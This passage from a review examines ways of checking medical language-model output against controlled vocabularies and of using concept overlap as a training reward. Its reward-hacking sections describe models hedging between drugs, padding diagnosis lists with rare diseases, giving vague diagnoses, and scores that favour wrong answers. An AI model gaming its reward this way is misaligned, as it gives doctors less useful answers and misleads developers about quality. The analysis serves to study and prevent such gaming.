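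GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims across 1,106 gene sets. The agent could check nearly all of them, and it labelled 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted. It gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. GeneAgent revised its text for 703 of the 794 gene sets that had at least one claim without full support.

Human reviewers checked the agent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten gene sets and judged 122 (92%) correct. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 96%, but it should be wider because claims about the same gene set are not independent. The reviewers judged whether each verdict followed from the evidence the agent had retrieved, so the 92% measures how well the agent read the records. A true claim that the databases contradict or omit could still count as correctly refuted.

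Wang and colleagues found cases of this kind among GeneAgent's worst results. In some, the agent rejected an accurate name because the databases were too limited, and in others it accepted a poor name after querying an unsuitable database. None of the three labels means "no record", which may make the agent more likely to reject accurate names.

The loop improved the names somewhat. GeneAgent produced 170 names that were more than 90% similar in meaning to the expected one, compared with 104 for GPT-4 without the check. On the largest group of 1,000 gene sets, average similarity rose only from 0.689 to 0.705.

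### Checking ChatGPT's biomedical statements

Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, check the terms in a claim separately from the relation between them. They ask GPT-4 models for pairs such as a disease and one of its symptoms, or a disease and a drug for it. Software then looks up each term in an ontology for its type, such as the Disease Ontology or ChEBI, which covers chemicals. A term passes if it exactly matches a name or synonym.

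| Type of term | Terms with an exact match |
|---|---|
| Diseases | 97–98% |
| Genetic processes | 96% |
| Drugs | 91% |
| Gene names | 80% |
| Symptoms | 40–64% |

Symptoms did worst, again because of everyday wording, so many of the failures were probably false alarms.

To check the relation, software searches PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the ontologies. It counts a pair as verified if both terms appear together in at least one abstract. Depending on when the abstracts were published, this verified 85% to 90% of the disease–drug pairs and 49% to 62% of the disease–symptom pairs.

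This is a much weaker test than a search for a triple. An abstract that warns against giving metformin to patients with kidney failure mentions both terms, so it would "verify" the claim that metformin treats kidney failure. Hamed and Rocha acknowledge that the method can overestimate weak associations and can't show causation.

They also developed a more flexible way to match symptoms. Software retrieves the 30 closest terms from the symptom ontology, and seven language models vote on which fits best. This matched all 10,000 test symptoms to a term. At least four models chose the same term for 77% of the symptoms, and only two or three did for the rest.

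Hamed and Rocha conclude that the method reduced hallucination to zero in this case. But the models had to choose from a list of real terms, so if ChatGPT invented a symptom, this step could replace it with a real one and hide the error.

### Consulting SNOMED CT when the model is unsure

Software can also consult a vocabulary only for the claims that a model can't settle. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tried this on multiple-choice medical questions:

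1. The model writes out its reasoning about all the options without choosing one.
2. It then judges each option separately from that reasoning and answers "true", "false" or "unknown".
3. If any answer is "unknown", software retrieves SNOMED CT definitions and synonyms for that option.
4. The model judges all the question's options again, with the retrieved text added to its reasoning.

With GPT-5.5, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5% on 1,000 questions from the MedReason collection. Accuracy on individual answer options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

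In this design, SNOMED CT supplies evidence and the model gives the verdict. The retrieved text often isn't enough to answer the question, because SNOMED CT lacks information such as treatment guidelines. The text may also be irrelevant. For a question about X-ray views, the search for "left lateral" returned "Lateral openbite – left", a dental term. GPT-5.5 flagged the definition as seemingly wrong, ignored it and judged the option correctly. Someone who repeated the search would get the same text but couldn't derive the verdict from it.

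To test whether the SNOMED CT text mattered, the researchers repeated the second stage without it on 100 questions. Accuracy per option rose by only 0.2 points, from 91.8% to 92.0%, because one option out of 400 changed from wrong to right. The comparable gain in the full experiment was 4.2 points, although that experiment covered ten times as many questions.

This result suggests that the text helped, but the paper's descriptions of the second stage conflict. According to the main text, the model judges each option in isolation, but the published instructions tell it to compare all the options and mark exactly one as true. That rule could correct some errors without SNOMED CT, for instance when the model had marked two options as true in the first stage. If the model judged the options in isolation in the smaller test, that test would not show how much of the gain came from the rule.

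The reported gains are also larger than the described procedure could produce. GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 95 options, so at most 95 questions could have reached the second stage. Yet 96 more questions were correct afterwards, even though 31 of those 95 options were still wrong. The other model, DeepSeek-R1, answered "unknown" for only 14 options, so it should have judged at most 56 options again, but its reported gain of 2.3 points amounts to about 92. Either the second stage ran on more questions than the paper describes or some of the figures are wrong, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from SNOMED CT.

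## Concept overlap as a training reward

The checks described so far run on text that a model has already written. Developers can also use them during training, by scoring each comparison with the vocabulary and adjusting the model so that its answers score higher. Weaknesses in a check then matter more, because the model may learn to make the errors that the check overlooks.

### Verifiable rewards in mathematics and medicine

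In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer by a fixed rule, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, give two examples of scoring, comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution and running code against tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with the recent progress of reasoning models.

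Medicine rarely has such an exact check. Tanna and Jindal point out that no program can decide whether ceftriaxone is the right first antibiotic for meningitis. Software can compare an answer with an expert's reference answer, but a right answer may be worded differently from the reference, and a wrong one may differ from it by only a drug name. Multiple-choice exams are an exception because a program only has to check the letter, but most clinical questions aren't multiple-choice.

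### The overlap formula

Tanna and Jindal compare concepts instead of words. The scispaCy linker finds the UMLS concept identifiers in the model's answer and in the reference. If *G* is the set from the answer and *R* the set from the reference, the score is

overlap = 2|*G* ∩ *R*| / (|*G*| + |*R*|)

Concept overlap is the F1 score applied to sets of concepts. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have the same identifier, so they count as a match. Heparin and warfarin both prevent blood clots but have different identifiers, so they don't.

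Suppose the reference contains two concepts, heparin and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). If the linker makes no mistakes, different answers would score as follows:

| Concepts in the answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heparin, pulmonary embolism | 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) | 1.00 |
| Heparin, warfarin, pulmonary embolism | 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) | 0.67 |
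| Warfarin, pulmonary embolism | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |

An answer that names both drugs scores much higher than one that names only the wrong drug, so hedging can pay. Suppose the right drug is heparin with probability *p* and warfarin otherwise. An answer that names only heparin has an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

An answer that names both drugs always scores 0.8, which is higher than the expected score for naming one drug when *p*, the probability that the named drug is correct, is below 0.6. If the reference contains only the drug, naming both scores 0.67 and naming the wrong one scores 0, so naming both has the higher expected score when *p* is below two thirds.

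Tanna and Jindal suggest that their score is harder to exploit by hedging or padding than a learned reward model, but they haven't tested this. They are partly right about padding, because every unrelated concept in an answer lowers the score. A list of five drugs that includes heparin scores only 0.5, the same as naming the wrong drug alone. The formula penalizes a short hedge between two plausible drugs much less, even though such an answer doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

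The score also ignores negation and the relations between concepts. Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that an answer with all the right entities in a nonsensical order would still score well.

### From scores to training

To train the model, Tanna and Jindal use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes four answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward *r* with the average for the group:

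advantage = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Because the comparison is relative, an answer can become more likely without being good. Suppose one of the four answers names both drugs and the other three name only warfarin. If the answers differ only in overlap, their scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The hedged answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards hedging. An answer that named heparin alone would have had the highest advantage.

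If all four answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This can happen with an overlap reward early in training, when the model may write text too incoherent for the linker to find any concepts in it.

### The judge in the combined reward

Overlap makes up less than a third of the full reward, which is

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × overlap + 0.1 × consistency

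The consistency term lowers the reward for repeated phrases. The judge is a copy of Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, which training leaves unchanged. It rates each answer's accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety without seeing the reference, and gives a probability for each score from 0 to 5. If *p*ₖ is the probability of score *k*, the printed formula for the judge term is

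judge = 1 − *H* / log₂ 6, where *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the judge puts all the probability on one score, and log₂ 6 when all six scores are equally likely.

The formula for this term doesn't depend on whether the scores are high or low, although Tanna and Jindal describe it as rewarding distributions "concentrated on high scores". The term equals 1 if the judge puts all its probability on a score of 0, just as it does for a score of 5, but only 0.61 if the judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5.

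This could reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose both have a full consistency score:

| Answer | Judge's opinion | Judge term | Overlap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for pulmonary embolism | Certainly 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Heparin for pulmonary embolism | 4 or 5, equally likely | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The wrong answer receives a higher reward than the right one, even though the judge correctly scored it 0. The researchers' code may differ from the printed formula. A simple correction would be to set this term to the judge's average score divided by 5, which would give 0 for the wrong answer and 0.9 for the right one.

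### The linker in the overlap term

The overlap score is not really "without a model in the loop", because it depends on scispaCy's trained linker.

*Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) reports a manual check of scispaCy's links on 40 answer options from MedQA, the exam questions that Tanna and Jindal used. Only 46.7% of the links were correct, well below the 78% precision that Tanna and Jindal report for a different sample. scispaCy found at least one correct concept in 36 of the 40 options, so about one reference answer in ten might have no correct concept to match. MetaMap, an older linker, found at least one in every option, but only 35.6% of its links were correct.

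Some of these errors would cancel out when the answer and the reference use the same words, but they matter more when the wording differs. If the linker wrongly adds one concept to a perfect answer about heparin and pulmonary embolism, the score falls from 1 to 0.8, the same score as an answer that hedges.

Random errors of this kind mainly slow training, but consistent ones can change what the model learns. For example, if the linker recognises one name for a drug but misses another, training will favour the name it recognises. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a checker's systematic biases "directly corrupt the training objective" when its verdicts are used as rewards.

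### How much overlap improved the answers

Tanna and Jindal trained three small models on MedQA, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers, and tested the models on 500 questions held back from training. The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers.

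The table shows two measures. Exact match is supposed to count answers that reproduce the reference word for word, and Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Model | Measure | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Exact match | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.700 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Token-F1 | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.202 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Exact match | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.650 |
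| Llama-3.2-3B | Token-F1 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match | 0.565 | 0.775 | Training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Token-F1 | 0.126 | 0.134 | Training collapsed |

For Phi-3-mini, the gain in exact match over fine-tuning is 10 questions out of 500 and is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The gain in Token-F1 is significant, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.09.

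For Llama, the combined reward beat fine-tuning by 8 points on exact match. But a third method, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, reached 0.640 in a single run, one point below the combined reward.

Qwen2.5-7B collapsed between steps 250 and 500 at every setting Tanna and Jindal tried. They attribute this to how GRPO limits a model's drift from its starting point, although the two smaller models trained the same way without collapsing. Fine-tuning alone gave Qwen2.5-7B an exact-match score of 0.775, the best in the study, so they recommend it over their own reward for a model of that size.

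To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers also trained Phi-3-mini with only the judge or only overlap, keeping the small consistency term in both cases:

| Reward | Exact match | Token-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Overlap only | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Judge and overlap | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Training on overlap alone was only slightly better than no training (0.560) and much worse than fine-tuning (0.680). Adding overlap to the judge raised exact match by about 3 points, a gain the abstract attributes to the vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that this difference isn't significant either (*p* = 0.18).

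Before training, overlap had looked like the better of the two signals. On 500 answers from the original Phi-3-mini, its correlation with exact match was 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the judge. A score can therefore rank a model's ordinary answers fairly well and still be a poor training target.

The two measures are also inconsistent if "exact match" means that an answer reproduces the reference exactly. Such an answer has a Token-F1 of 1, so if 70% of answers did this, the average Token-F1 would be at least 0.70, but the reported average is 0.202. "Exact match" must therefore count something else, perhaps any answer that contains the reference within a longer text.

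If so, the significant gain in Token-F1 may partly reflect shorter answers. For example, a ten-word answer that contains a one-word reference has a Token-F1 of 0.18. Cutting the answer to five words raises this to 0.33, even if the medical content stays the same. An exact-match test of this kind also couldn't detect hedging, because an answer that named both heparin and warfarin would count as correct.

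The researchers repeated the training on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, with the same weights. Token-F1 was again higher than with fine-tuning, at 0.183 against 0.150 for Phi-3-mini and 0.142 against 0.121 for Llama. Because they trained the models afresh on PubMedQA questions, this shows that the training method works on a second dataset but doesn't show whether a model trained on one dataset does better on another. They also suggest using the reward in law and other sciences, but haven't tried it.

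### Rewarding the entities on a path

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use the UMLS to reward a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They take paths through the graph, in which each triple is one hop, and use a language model to turn each path into a multiple-choice question. Each question therefore has a correct answer and a recorded path that leads to it.

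They created 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. Their main model, Qwen3 14B, first learned from worked solutions to 19,660 of these, and then practised on the other 5,000 with GRPO. The reward has two parts. The first is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second depends on coverage, which is the share of the path's terms that appear in the model's reasoning:

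path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two terms appear

The maximum is 1.5, and software reduces the path reward if the reasoning is repetitive. With no repetition, the extremes are:

| Answer | No path terms | All path terms |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | 0.5 |

So a wrong answer that mentions the whole path can receive five times the reward of a right answer that mentions none of it. Kansal and Jha sample only two answers per question, so if these were the two, training would push the model towards the wrong answer.

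The pair should be rare, because a right answer usually earns more than 0.5 once its reasoning mentions two of the path's terms. With the same reasoning, a right answer also earns 1.1 more than a wrong one. The more general weakness is that coverage doesn't penalize extra terms, so a model can raise it by mentioning every disease and drug that might be on the path. The overlap formula would at least discourage this.

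Kansal and Jha describe the reward as checking the model's reasoning against the triples, but the formula only checks for the names of the entities. Matching words avoids the errors of a trained linker but misses synonyms. The formula also doesn't check whether the model has connected the entities correctly.

The reasoning can relate only loosely to the path, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and the recorded path runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The trained model chose the right option without mentioning either. Its reasoning also included the false claim that the patient was "not yet of childbearing age", which path coverage wouldn't detect.

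### Results on longer paths

The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions built from paths of two to five hops. The 14B model got 83.6% right, compared with 76.0% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning on all 24,660 questions. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although neither version had trained on paths that long. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts.

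A comparison of rewards on the smaller Qwen3 8B suggests that the path reward deserves only part of the credit:

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 70.9% |
| Path terms only | 79.3% |
| Answer only, with the larger penalty for errors | 79.5% |
| Path terms and answer, with the larger penalty | 82.2% |
| Path terms and answer, without a penalty | 68.0% |

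Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and adding the path reward raised it by another 2.7. Rewarding only the path terms did almost as well as rewarding only the answer, which is striking because the path reward never used the correct option. Small differences warrant caution, since removing the penalty for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points (bottom row).

Some of the gain over fine-tuning may also come from training more of the model. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, while reinforcement learning changed the whole model. When the researchers limited reinforcement learning to the added parameters, the 8B model's accuracy was 66.8%, lower than with fine-tuning alone.

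Training and test questions come from the same graph. In the main text, the researchers say the two sets are strictly separated "at the path and entity levels", but in an appendix they explain that they deliberately let the sets share entities and single triples. Most test questions have at least one triple in common with a training question. The overlap doesn't seem to have made the test questions easier, since accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared triples and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three.

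A shared graph can still help in other ways. The model's training questions came from the same procedure as the test questions, with the same kinds of relation and the same style of wrong options. It outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger models from late 2025, on the longest paths, but those models had not been trained on such questions. Its accuracy was highest on five-hop questions, at 89.3%, so the number of hops may be a poor measure of difficulty.

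### Does skill with paths carry over to patients?

In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had already trained language models to judge UMLS paths and found that this skill transferred poorly. Tanna and Jindal incorrectly describe that work as using graph traversal to score reasoning.

The researchers took 326 notes on intensive care patients and used software to find the medical concepts in each. They followed the graph for up to two hops from each concept. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's diagnoses. The models then learned tasks such as picking the one valid path out of ten.

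Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-1 score on the task it was trained on rose from 19 to 85 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the reference. But the model's score on a similar measure for writing diagnoses from patient notes fell from 21 to 13 after the same training.

Even a small change in the task could hurt performance. After supervised fine-tuning on sets of ten paths, the model's score for choosing between two paths fell from 79 to 34. Results on MedQA were mixed. Qwen3-8B improved from 44% to 57%, compared with 51% when trained directly on MedQA questions, while Qwen2.5-7B gained only about one point.

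The scoring was also sometimes too strict. In one task, the model had to name the next concept on a path and wrote "Hyperkalemia", the medical term for too much potassium in the blood. The graph called this concept "K excess", so exact word matching marked the answer wrong. Comparing concept identifiers might have avoided this.

Kansal and Jha argue that the transfer was poor because the models had no curriculum that taught them to combine simple facts into longer chains. That may be part of the explanation, but their results don't establish it, because ICD-Bench comes from the same graph as the training questions. Khatwani and colleagues tested their models on patient notes and exam questions that didn't come from the graph. Kansal and Jha would need to test their model on similar material to show that a curriculum solves the problem.

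### Rewards that check claims and triples

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, check the claims in a model's reasoning instead of looking for names. They built a graph of lung medicine with 59,038 concepts and 164,308 relations. The reward has three parts. One scores the diagnosis, another depends on whether the steps in the reasoning follow the graph's relations in the right direction, and the third is the share of claims that the graph supports:

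(supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

This has the opposite weakness to path coverage. A model can score 1.0 by making one safe claim, while a model that makes ten claims, nine of them supported, scores only 0.9.

Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on diagnosis. On 300 patient records, the 14B model's average score was 4.3575 out of 5 before this stage and 4.3583 after it. Its score on written questions about lung disease rose from 4.30 to 4.42. Most of the improvement in diagnosis came earlier, from supervised fine-tuning on patient records and questions based on the graph.

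*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a somewhat stronger case for rewarding the reasoning. Each training question has a graph of the reasoning that leads to the right answer. The reward depends on how many of the graph's concepts and triples the model reproduces, and on whether the triples form an unbroken chain. The model scored 75.4% on MedQA, the same as AlphaMed-8B, which learned from a reward for final answers only.

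The quality of the reasoning differed greatly. When three language models scored the reasoning behind correct answers, MedCEG averaged 8.64 across five criteria, while AlphaMed scored 0.98 for logical coherence. However, MedCEG's graphs come from explanations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, not from a controlled vocabulary, so its reward measures agreement with another model's reasoning. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed graph could reinforce mistakes.

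### Reward gaming during training

Hedging has already appeared in medical training with a different kind of check. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7B model to list possible diagnoses for pathology cases, and used a larger language model to check whether the list included the right one. The researchers found that models could raise their scores by adding rare diseases to every list, or by giving diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases.

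Concept overlap should be less vulnerable to vague answers, because a broad category and a specific disease have different identifiers. In the earlier example, "anticoagulant" would score no better than "warfarin". Concept overlap protects less against extra diagnoses, since listing two diagnoses can score higher on average than guessing one.

Hua and colleagues made two changes. The first was a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case or are too vague. The checker treats a diagnosis as too vague if it also matches most of the similar diseases that doctors had considered and ruled out.

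The second change was to make the reward depend on the length of the list and the position of the right diagnosis. If the right diagnosis is at position *i* in a list of *n*, the reward is

e^(−*i*/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + … + e^(−*n*/τ))

With τ at 1.5, the value used for final diagnoses, a correct diagnosis given alone earns 1. In a list of two, it earns 0.66 if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second. The rewards for all the positions in a list add up to 1, whatever its length. The expected reward for a list is therefore a weighted average of the probabilities that each diagnosis is right, so on this part of the reward, listing several diagnoses never beats giving only the likeliest one. Unfortunately, this also discourages the longer lists doctors need early in a case.

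More accurate checks also help, but they don't eliminate gaming. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models that scored answers against lists of criteria. The stronger one agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, and the weaker one 76% to 82%. Even with the stronger scorer, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the credits newly given for medical criteria during training.

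Even an exact check can train a model to behave badly if it scores only the final decision. Murphy and Saenz used simulated patients, for whom software could calculate the best sequence of questions and the best action. A model had to decide what to ask and when to stop. Training on the outcome alone often raised the average reward, but in some cases the model stopped after one question or failed on rare, high-risk patients. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty made the diagnostic results better and more stable, although the test set had only two high-risk cases.

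Developers can look for gaming by scoring the same answers with a second, stricter check that is not used in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* does this for rules written as computer code, where an exact check is available. The researchers trained a 4B model on deliberately weakened checks and scored every answer with the exact one. Compared with training on the exact check, training on one overly generous check lowered the true score in every repeat of the experiment, and training on another lowered it even more.

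Medicine has no exact check for this purpose, but some tests are easy. For the overlap reward, a developer could count how many drugs the model names per answer before and after training. If the count rises on questions that ask for one drug, the model has probably learned to hedge.

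## Missing terms and changing versions

A check can only work if the vocabulary has the right entry. MedDRA version 23.0, released on 1 March 2020, had no terms for COVID-19. O'Hare and colleagues describe how MedDRA's maintainers added 68 in a special release on 19 April. During those seven weeks, a check that flagged every diagnosis without a MedDRA term would have raised a false alarm each time a model correctly mentioned the disease.

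### Three kinds of gap

With COVID-19, the concept itself was absent, but in other cases the vocabulary has the concept and lacks only the wording. Until July 2026, for example, 429 SNOMED CT concepts had names with the American spelling "sulfate" but not the British "sulphate", so a search for the exact British name would have failed. SNOMED International then added the British spelling as a synonym.

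A vocabulary may also cover only part of a phrase's meaning, so that expressing the whole requires combining codes. Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, give the example of "cold-induced tingling in fingers", a phrase from a medical exam question. SNOMED CT has "Paresthesia of finger", which means tingling or numbness in a finger, but no concept that also names cold as the cause. To record the full meaning, someone would have to attach the cause to the existing concept.

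Some gaps are deliberate. Sharma lists severity, frequency and numerical test results among the things that MedDRA leaves out. Comparing MedDRA terms will therefore usually miss the error when a summary turns a mild rash into a severe one, and later releases are unlikely to change this.

New releases can also create gaps. In July 2026 SNOMED International withdrew 11 concepts for patients "awaiting" a procedure because its editors consider this administrative information, and it named no replacements.

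### How much the vocabularies cover

Coverage is the share of the meanings a task needs that the vocabulary can express. It is much harder to measure than the share of phrases that match a name, because someone has to look for an equivalent concept before counting a meaning as missing.

Dilworth and colleagues analysed 54,986 searches in a SNOMED CT browser between 7 and 11 December 2025. Only 15.1% matched the wording of a SNOMED CT term. A search can fail because of a misspelling or an unlisted synonym as well as a missing concept, so the unmatched 85% is not a measure of how many concepts SNOMED CT lacks.

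The researchers' own test set suggests that the true gap is much smaller. They extracted phrases from 7,663 biomedical questions and found 3,530 that matched no concept's main label. They then searched these by hand until they had 100 with no equivalent concept. They mention a low yield, so many of the rejected phrases probably did have an equivalent, although they rejected some for other reasons.

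Hospital notes give a similar picture, since many of the phrases that led models to invent SNOMED CT codes had a real code.

The best evidence on patients' own language comes from the AskaPatient posts in the ALTA competition. Douglas added names from SNOMED CT and a vocabulary of consumer health terms to MedDRA's own, for an average of about 2.65 names per concept. He then searched by spelling and meaning. The candidates included the right concept for 97.4% of 849 phrases in the validation set, or 99.2% after he corrected errors in the labels. These methods can therefore link most of the missing wording to MedDRA concepts. But annotators had already assigned a MedDRA term to every phrase, so the test can't show how often MedDRA lacks a concept that patients need.

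Comparing two vocabularies can reveal missing concepts more directly. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes* (2025), work on a map between SNOMED CT and MedDRA included a review of just under 7,500 terms from medicines regulators, which added about 100 concepts to SNOMED CT. The full gap may be larger, because terms outside SNOMED CT's scope would not have been added.

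Older coverage figures may be out of date. In 2020 Marcilly and colleagues reported that 67% of MedDRA's preferred terms had at least one defining relation taken from SNOMED CT. Both vocabularies have since grown. MedDRA went from 76,364 current lowest level terms in September 2022 to 81,143 in September 2025, an increase of 6%. Figures for rare diseases may go out of date even faster, because SNOMED International and Orphanet, a rare-disease database, update the map between their vocabularies every year.

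### What to do when there is no match

Suppose a note mentions cold-induced tingling in the fingers. One summary repeats this correctly, while another blames vibration instead of cold. If every step works as intended, the possible responses have these effects:

| Response to the gap | Correct summary | Wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Return "no match" and flag the phrase | False alarm | Caught |
| Return "no match" and ignore the phrase | Passes | Miss |
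| Use the nearest broader concept | Passes | Miss |
| Build a combined expression | Passes | Caught |
| Propose a new term | No change until a release includes it | No change until a release includes it |

With the broader concept, the check misses the error because both causes of tingling fall under "Paresthesia of finger". Using the broader concept is still better than ignoring the phrase, since it would catch a summary that moved the tingling to the toes.

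### Falling back to a broader concept

Finding the nearest broader concept is difficult for ordinary embedding searches, which measure how similar two phrases are but not which one is more general. Dilworth and colleagues therefore trained embedding models on SNOMED CT's hierarchy. Their models place general concepts near the centre of a curved space and specific ones near its edge. The score for a phrase *q* and a candidate *A* is

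*s*(*q*, *A*) = −[*d*(*q*, *A*) + λ(‖*A*‖ − ‖*q*‖)]

Here *d* is the distance between the two, ‖*A*‖ and ‖*q*‖ are their distances from the centre, and λ controls how strongly the score favours general concepts. If two candidates are equally far from the phrase, the more general one wins. (The paper prints the formula twice, once with the sign of the second term reversed, but only this version fits its explanation.)

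The researchers tested several methods on their 100 phrases without an equivalent, using the September 2025 release of SNOMED CT. A human annotator had chosen the most specific broader concept for each phrase. In the last two columns, any concept up to four levels above the annotator's choice also counts as correct.

| Method | Nearest broader concept ranked first | Nearest in top five | Any accepted broader concept ranked first | Any accepted in top five |
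|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for matching words (BM25) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| SapBERT | 9% | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| OnT, trained on part of SNOMED CT | 10% | 17% | 13% | 26% |
| HiT, trained on all of SNOMED CT | 9% | 17% | 16% | 33% |

HiT learns only the hierarchy, and OnT also learns some of the other relations. Both did better than SapBERT when more general answers counted as correct, but their results were still poor. Even with about 11 acceptable answers per phrase, HiT's first choice was right for only 16 of the 100 phrases. Software that always accepted the first choice would link most phrases to an unsuitable concept, which could cause both misses and false alarms.

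Results were better on phrases for concepts that SNOMED CT gained between 2014 and 2017. The researchers trained the models on the 2014 release, which lacked these concepts. HiT ranked an accepted broader concept first for 41% of the phrases and in the top five for 70%. This test was easier, partly because about 5% of its phrase–concept pairs had the same meaning and some shared words.

On these phrases, HiT's first accepted answer ranked 11th on average. This average doesn't guarantee a valid broader concept on the first page of results, although Dilworth and colleagues conclude that a user is sure to see one there. On the 100 hand-checked phrases, the average rank was 392. For now, the method seems better suited to suggesting candidates to a person than to automatic checking.

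### Building a combined expression

SNOMED CT has a grammar for joining concepts into an expression, such as a disease with its location and cause. Korchmar, Huser and colleagues, in *Automating data standardization through ad hoc SNOMED modeling with LLM*, use a language model to build such expressions from a list of permitted options:

1. The model chooses a broad category for the term, such as "clinical finding".
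2. Software looks up which relations SNOMED CT allows for that category, and the model picks one.
3. The model picks a value for the relation, such as a part of the body.
4. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows logically from the definitions, uses the expression so far to narrow the remaining options.
5. When the options run out, the reasoner places the finished expression in the hierarchy.

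The model never writes a code from memory, so it can't invent one, but it can still choose the wrong option. The researchers tried the method on 45 simple medical terms and had one expert judge the results. Their abstract gives no accuracy figure, so the pilot shows only that the method can work.

In one of its examples, the method placed "pyogenic abscess of liver" below the existing concept "Pyogenic hepatic abscess", although the two phrases mean the same thing. A check that required identical concepts would wrongly report a mismatch. Accepting any concept below the right one would avoid this error, but the check would then miss outputs that added unsupported detail, such as "pyogenic abscess of liver" where the source mentioned only a liver abscess.

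The permitted combinations also change. In July 2026 SNOMED CT gained three relations for describing devices, including "Has additive". Software with older rules would reject a valid expression that used one of them.

### Proposing a new term

MedDRA users can propose terms through an online tool, and medical officers review each request. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports that the maintainers processed 1,083 requests for that release and approved 871 of them, or 80%. These included both new terms and changes to existing ones.

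A check against the released vocabulary won't find a proposed term until a release includes it, which can take months. But the maintainers publish approved changes in English every week. A developer could use these files to recognise a term that is approved but not yet released, and send it to a reviewer instead of treating it as invented.

A new term may also fix only half of the problem. Version 25.1 added "COVID-19 rebound", for cases where the illness returns, as a lowest level term under the preferred term "COVID-19". This ends the false alarms on the phrase, but a check that compares preferred terms will still miss a summary that reports a first infection as a rebound.

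### What changes between releases

Version drift is the change in a vocabulary's terms, codes or meanings from one release to the next. The table shows how much changed in some recent releases. The figures for MedDRA 29.0 come from a drug safety newsletter, RegIntelHub (2026).

| Release | Reported changes |
|---|---|
| MedDRA 25.1, September 2022 | 577 more lowest level terms, including a net gain of 180 preferred terms |
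| MedDRA 29.0, March 2026 | 1,042 approved requests out of 1,380; one high level term added and one merged |
| SNOMED CT, July 2026 (concepts mapped to ICD-10 only) | 84 added, 58 updated, 54 retired |
| ICD-10-CM, October 2026 | 190 new codes |

These changes affect only a small part of each vocabulary. The 577 terms made up less than 1% of MedDRA's total. But the changes can matter a great deal for particular subjects, as the COVID-19 terms did.

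In MedDRA 25.1, 9,304 of the 85,668 lowest level terms (11%) were retired but still in the files. In SNOMED CT, the names of a retired concept can remain active, so software has to check the status of both the concept and the name.

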